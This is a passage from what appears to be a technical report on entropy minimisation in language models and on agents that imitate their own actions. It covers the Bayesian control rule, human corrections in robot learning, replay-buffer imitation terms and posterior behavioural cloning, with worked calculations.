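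Both papers attribute this to weaker mathematical reasoning in the starting model, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that its confidence is a poor guide to correctness. They did not measure the covariance directly. Qwen's familiarity with the test problems could also explain the difference, since it would make Qwen's most likely answers unusually accurate. Llama did gain 3.5 points on code with simple self-distillation, so the weakness does not extend to every task and method.

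A capable model's confidence can also be a poor guide to the right answer on a particular task. Agarwal and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict which statements a given person would agree with, based on that person's other statements. Three forms of entropy minimisation raised its accuracy from 65.9% to between 66.0% and 66.3%. The gain may have been small because the model's general impressions of what people value are little help in predicting one individual's views, even when the model becomes more confident in them.

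How much a model gains also depends on its earlier training. By training on one question, Gao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B from 29.6% to 37.3%, but its instruction-tuned version only from 43.1% to 44.5%. SePT similarly raised the base model by 6.7 points and the instruction-tuned version by 0.5. If much of the benefit comes from completing and formatting answers, a model that has already learned to do this has less to gain.

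For a model already trained by reinforcement learning, the same procedure lowered average accuracy from 44.1% to 39.1%. Scores improved when reinforcement learning followed entropy minimisation, but fell steadily when the order was reversed.

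## Control agents that imitate their own actions

A robot or a game-playing program acts in an environment that responds to each action. The response is evidence about what the agent should do, but the action itself is not, because the agent's own policy produced it. A learner that treats its own actions as if an expert had taken them can become confident without having learned anything. (Worked figures without a named source are again this report's own calculations.)

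### Actions as interventions

Ortega and Braun (2010), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, illustrate this with a statistician modelling a series of numbers. She observes the first number, updates her model, and then draws a second number from the model herself. She can learn about the source of the series from the first number, but she should not update on the second because it only reflects what her model already assumed. If the source then produces a third number that depends on her second, she should update on the third and treat the second as a fixed condition. In causal inference, a value that someone sets from outside in this way is called an intervention, as opposed to an observation.

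The distinction matters for an agent that can call on several experts, each suited to one possible environment, but does not know which environment it is in. The agent gives each expert a weight. At every step it picks an expert at random according to the weights and takes the action which that expert suggests. A naive use of Bayes' rule updates the weights on everything in the record:

w(m) ∝ P(m) × Π_t P(a_t | m, past) × P(o_t | m, past, a_t)

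Here m is an expert, P(m) its starting weight, a_t an action and o_t the observation that follows. The factor for a_t raises the weight of any expert likely to have taken that action, although the agent chose it without knowing the environment. Ortega and Braun derive a rule that leaves this factor out:

v(m) ∝ P(m) × Π_t P(o_t | m, past, a_t)

They call it the Bayesian control rule and prove that it converges to the right expert under certain conditions. The agent has to keep visiting situations in which the experts' predictions differ, or it will gather no evidence against a wrong one.

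### Mistaking one's own actions for an expert's

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) gives a minimal example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's record correctly learns that the opened box always contains the prize. An agent that uses this model without knowing where the prize is will pick a box at random. If it then treats its pick as if the expert had made it, it predicts the prize with certainty, when the true chance is one half.

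In a longer example, an agent chooses repeatedly among five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert the agent imitates pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10%. Under the naive rule, pulling an arm multiplies its odds of being the best, relative to each other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A pull that pays nothing should cut those odds to a third, but the two effects together double them. After one failed pull, the agent's probability that the arm is the best rises from 20% to 33%, when it should fall to 8%.

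Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of 20 pulls for each rule. The naive agent settled mostly on a wrong arm in two of its runs. The agent without the action factor ended mostly on the best arm in all three.

The network's weights do not change during these runs. The agent sharpens because it conditions on a history that includes its own past actions. Training can also lead an agent to mistake its own actions for the expert's. Suppose a learner has seen an expert go left once, and estimates how often the expert goes left by adding one to the counts of left and right. Its estimate is (1 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 0.67. If it then acts on this estimate and counts its own actions as further demonstrations, the estimate stays at 0.67 on average over many runs. But in a quarter of the runs it settles below one half, even though the only real demonstration was of left.

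Counting its own actions as data also makes the learner less responsive to new demonstrations. At the start, one demonstration of right would have moved the estimate from 0.67 to 0.50. After 1,000 of the learner's own actions, the same demonstration moves it by less than 0.001.

The mistake is harmless if the agent can see everything that the expert's choice depended on, or if its observations are rich enough to reveal it. Otherwise, an expert can supply the missing information during training. The agent takes its own action, the expert says what the right action would have been, and only the expert's choice counts towards the loss. DAgger, an imitation method from 2011, collects labels of this kind, and *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) cites work showing that it solves the problem. According to *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024),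 a model can first learn the structure of a task from data that cause the delusion, then lose the delusion with a little retraining on the correct distribution. An agent that has only a fixed set of recorded demonstrations cannot query an expert, and Ortega and colleagues describe that case as an open problem.

### Corrections diluted by the agent's own actions

Even when an expert supplies corrections, the agent's own actions can outnumber them. Suppose a robot takes a wrong action half the time in some state. Each refit uses a large dataset for that state, with 90% fresh samples from the robot's current policy and 10% human corrections, all of them right. An exact refit matches the action frequencies in this dataset, so the wrong action's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.45, then to 0.405. It takes 38 refits to fall below 1%, whereas a single refit on the corrections alone would reduce it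 to zero.

The table follows the same procedure from two starting points, with entropy in nats.

| Refits | Wrong action, starting at 0.5 | Entropy | Wrong action, starting at 0.9 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.900 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.688 | 0.810 | 0.486 |
| 2 | 0.405 | 0.675 | 0.729 | 0.584 |
| 10 | 0.174 | 0.463 | 0.314 | 0.622 |
| 30 | 0.021 | 0.103 | 0.038 | 0.162 |

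Training on the robot's own actions slows correction equally in both cases, but entropy falls throughout in the first case and rises before it falls in the second. Slow correction is therefore a separate problem from loss of entropy. In the first case, the robot's own data keep entropy higher than corrections alone would, and all of the extra entropy comes from mistakes.

Giving the corrections more weight helps. If they make up half of each refit, the wrong action falls below 1% after six.

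Removing the actions that a human overrides also lowers the error rate. Suppose the robot attempts the wrong action in 50 of 100 visits, and a human stops it in 10 of them and does the right thing instead. If the record keeps the 10 stopped attempts, it contains 50 wrong actions and 60 right ones, so the next policy errs about 45% of the time. Removing them leaves 40 wrong actions and reduces the error rate to 40%.

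### When silence counts as approval

The human does not respond to most of a supervised robot's actions. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) describes how different methods use these actions. HG-DAgger lets the human decide when to take over and trains only on the human's actions. Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) also trains on the robot's actions but gives the interventions more weight. The paper's own method lets the teacher rate the uncorrected stretches, because a non-expert teacher may fail to correct poor behaviour.

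Sirius, the method of Liu and colleagues, treats the robot's actions as acceptable when the operator doesn't intervene, except just before a takeover. It gives zero weight to the 15 robot actions before each intervention. These cover about two seconds, the reaction time Liu and colleagues observed in their operator. Interventions make up half of the reweighted data, the original demonstrations keep the share they had before reweighting, and the robot's other actions make up the rest.

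On four manipulation tasks, Sirius had a higher success rate than IWR and the other methods tested, by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots. In two simulated tasks, performance peaked when interventions made up half the data. It was lower when interventions kept their natural share, and when they completely replaced the robot's own actions. Liu and colleagues suggest that too many interventions limit the diversity of the data. Performance also dropped when they included the actions before a takeover. Each experiment used a single human operator, so the two-second window may not suit other people.

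Keeping only uncorrected actions works like the success filter in reward-selected imitation, except that the lack of a correction takes the place of a reward. The filter's value depends on how reliably the human stops wrong actions and leaves right ones alone. Suppose 20% of a robot's actions are wrong. If the human stops 90% of the wrong actions and none of the right ones, only 2.4% of the uncorrected actions are wrong. If the human stops 30% of the wrong actions and 20% of the right ones, 17.9% of the uncorrected actions are wrong, barely better than the 20% without a filter.

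Real people may be closer to the second case. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks, for about 200,000 steps in all. They trained a reference policy for each task and used it to judge every action. By this measure, the robot's actions were almost as good when people intervened as when they did not. People intervened when progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. Whether a person intervenes is therefore only weak evidence about the quality of the robot's latest action.

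The corrections were also worse than both human demonstrations and the reference policy's actions. They often followed a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side. Strictly imitating them can therefore pull a policy between two incompatible ways of doing the task.

Teegavarapu and colleagues respond by using human actions as hints about what to try. Their method, Q-OIL, gives a bonus reward to each step that a human took over. A second value estimate, trained without the bonus, keeps the bonus from spreading back to the robot's actions that led to the takeover. Both value estimates also learn from the robot's own actions, but the imitation term uses only human actions. Without the bonus, the method is reinforcement learning plus imitation of the interventions. In tests on a two-armed robot, Q-OIL packed a bottle into a bag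 in 50% of attempts and poured coffee beans in 70%, compared with 0% and 30% without the bonus.

The pouring figures come from only ten attempts per method. Neither method imitated the robot's own actions, so the comparison does not measure how much doing so hurts performance. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) argues that most methods still make too little use of the behaviour that leads up to an intervention.

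### Imitation terms on a replay buffer

Many reinforcement learning agents store their experience in a replay buffer and train on samples from it. A designer who wants the policy to stay near some demonstrations can put them in the buffer and add an imitation term to the loss:

loss = −E[Q(s, a)] − λ E_buffer[log π(a|s)]

Q(s, a) is the estimated return from taking action a in state s, and λ sets the strength of the imitation term. At first, the buffer contains only demonstrations, so the term keeps the policy close to them. As the agent adds its own rollouts, the formula stays the same but the target becomes a mixture of the demonstrator and all the agent's past policies.

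Adding the agent's own actions to the buffer can reverse the imitation term's effect. Suppose the policy takes the right action 90% of the time and the demonstrator always takes it. On demonstrations alone, the expected push on that action's logit is +0.1λ. If the buffer instead holds 2,000 demonstration steps and 100,000 of the agent's own, in which it took the right action 70% of the time on average, the right action makes up 70.6% of the buffer and the push becomes −0.194λ. The term then undoes part of what the agent has learned. If the buffer keeps only recent rollouts, the push is close to zero on average and the term mostly adds drift.

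In self-play games, both sides' moves come from the policy, so an unweighted imitation term gives the loser's moves the same weight as the winner's. The policy's average score against an identical copy cannot reveal the damage. A rock-paper-scissors program that has drifted to 60% rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors still breaks even against itself, but it loses an average of 0.4 points per game to an opponent who always plays paper.

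Keeping human data in a separate buffer avoids the change of meaning. Q-OIL applies its imitation term only to a store of human actions. The robot training loop in *E2HiL* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has no imitation term but also separates the data. It stores human actions in both a demonstration buffer and a general buffer, and the robot's own actions only in the general buffer. Half of every training batch comes from the demonstration buffer, however long the robot has been running.

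### Keeping actions available for later learning

Imitation can remove useful actions before reinforcement learning begins. If a demonstrator sometimes takes an action but never does so in the recorded data, an exact fit gives it probability zero. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, prove that later training on the clone's own rollouts may then be unable to match the demonstrator. Their alternative allows for uncertainty about what the demonstrator would do. With a finite set of A actions and an even prior, it gives action a the probability

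π(a|s) = (N(s, a) + 1) / (N(s) + A)

where N(s, a) counts the demonstrations of a in state s and N(s) counts all demonstrations there. After two demonstrations of left and none of right, plain cloning never goes right, while this policy does so 25% of the time. After 100 demonstrations of left, it goes right about 1% of the time. Entropy falls from 0.562 to 0.055 nats as the evidence accumulates.

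Mixing a suitable amount of this policy into the plain clone preserves the clone's performance guarantee up to a constant factor. Adding the same amount of randomness in every state is less efficient, because it also changes the actions in states where the demonstrator's behaviour is well known. For continuous actions, Wagenmaker and colleagues train a set of predictors on resampled versions of the demonstrations, then add more noise to the recorded actions where the predictors disagree before fitting the policy.

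They tested this on 16 simulated manipulation tasks. After pretraining, each policy made 2,000 attempts at a task, and they trained a value function on the outcomes. The policy then proposed several actions at each step, and the robot took the one with the highest estimated value. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Pretraining | Before further learning | After further learning |
|---|---|---|
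| Plain cloning | 22.2 | 36.3 |
| Cloning with equal noise everywhere | 20.9 | 47.6 |
| Posterior behavioural cloning | 23.5 | 63.4 |

On a real robot with ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot, successes in 20 attempts rose from 3 to 5 with plain cloning and from 7 to 13 with the posterior version. Gains were smaller on some other simulated tasks, and too much noise lowered performance even before further learning.

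A further test on a lifting task separately varied the policy used to collect experience and the policy used to propose actions afterwards. With plain cloning in both roles, the success rate was 68.1%. Using the posterior policy only to propose actions at the end raised it to 82.7%, about the same as using it in both roles. The benefit in this task therefore came from better candidate actions, not from more informative exploration.

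These methods depend on counting only the demonstrator's actions. If the robot's own rollouts entered the data as demonstrations, the counts would grow and the predictors would all come to predict the robot's usual actions. The added noise would then shrink without any new evidence.

### Selecting samples by their effect on entropy

E2HiL controls entropy later, while a robot is learning from rewards and human takeovers. It estimates how much each sample will change the policy's entropy, using essentially the formula that Petrenko and colleagues apply to language models, with an entropy bonus included in the advantage. For each recorded state, it draws eight actions from the current policy and calculates the covariance between an action's log-probability and the product of its probability and advantage. It then keeps the samples whose estimates fall between the 5th and 90th percentiles of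 the batch by size, which removes those with the largest expected effect on entropy and those with almost none.

Deng and colleagues added this selection to HIL-SERL, a method for learning with human takeovers. On six real tasks, including folding a towel and inserting a block, average success rose from 66.7% to 84.2%. The share of steps under human control fell from 59.4% to 50.0%. On the block task, neither discarding the same number of samples at random nor filtering by advantage or by the gripper's position produced a comparable gain.

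On a cube-touching task, samples from human takeovers had an average estimated effect on entropy of 10.3, in the units of the covariance, against 0.2 for samples from the robot's own exploration. Most of the discarded samples came from takeovers. These results do not show how imitating the robot's own actions would affect entropy, because the policy was learning from estimated returns. The estimate also uses newly drawn actions instead of the recorded one, so it describes the state in which a person took over more than the correction itself.

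### Precision and discovery

Low entropy is useful for a skill the robot has already mastered. If inserting a peg takes 15 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the attempt, a policy that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 46% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in 86%. As with language models, lower entropy helps only if the most likely action is the right one.

The same certainty makes it harder for the robot to discover rewards. If a reward requires three actions in a row and the policy gives each a probability of 10%, the robot finds the sequence about once in 1,000 attempts. At 1% each, it finds the sequence about once in a million attempts.

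The cube task shows how the two can conflict. The robot had to learn to touch a cube that could appear at either of two positions. With E2HiL, it learned the first position after about 10,000 steps and still had enough entropy to keep exploring. It discovered the second at about 20,000 steps and mastered it by 33,000. HIL-SERL without the selection learned more slowly and needed more human help. This comparison is a single case study, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often it matters.

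Randomness can also help after training, when the robot cannot observe something important. Suppose a grasp from the left works on half of all objects, a grasp from the right works on the other half, and the camera cannot tell them apart. Suppose also that the robot does not remember failed attempts. If it always grasps from the left, it will fail on half the objects, however often it tries. If it chooses a side at random each time, it will lift 87.5% of all objects within three attempts, on average.

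A designer can vary a policy's entropy between states and between training and deployment. Posterior behavioural cloning keeps a policy's actions precise in states with many demonstrations and varied in states with few. A robot can also explore with a stochastic policy during training and take the most likely action when deployed, which makes it precise without removing the alternatives from its weights.
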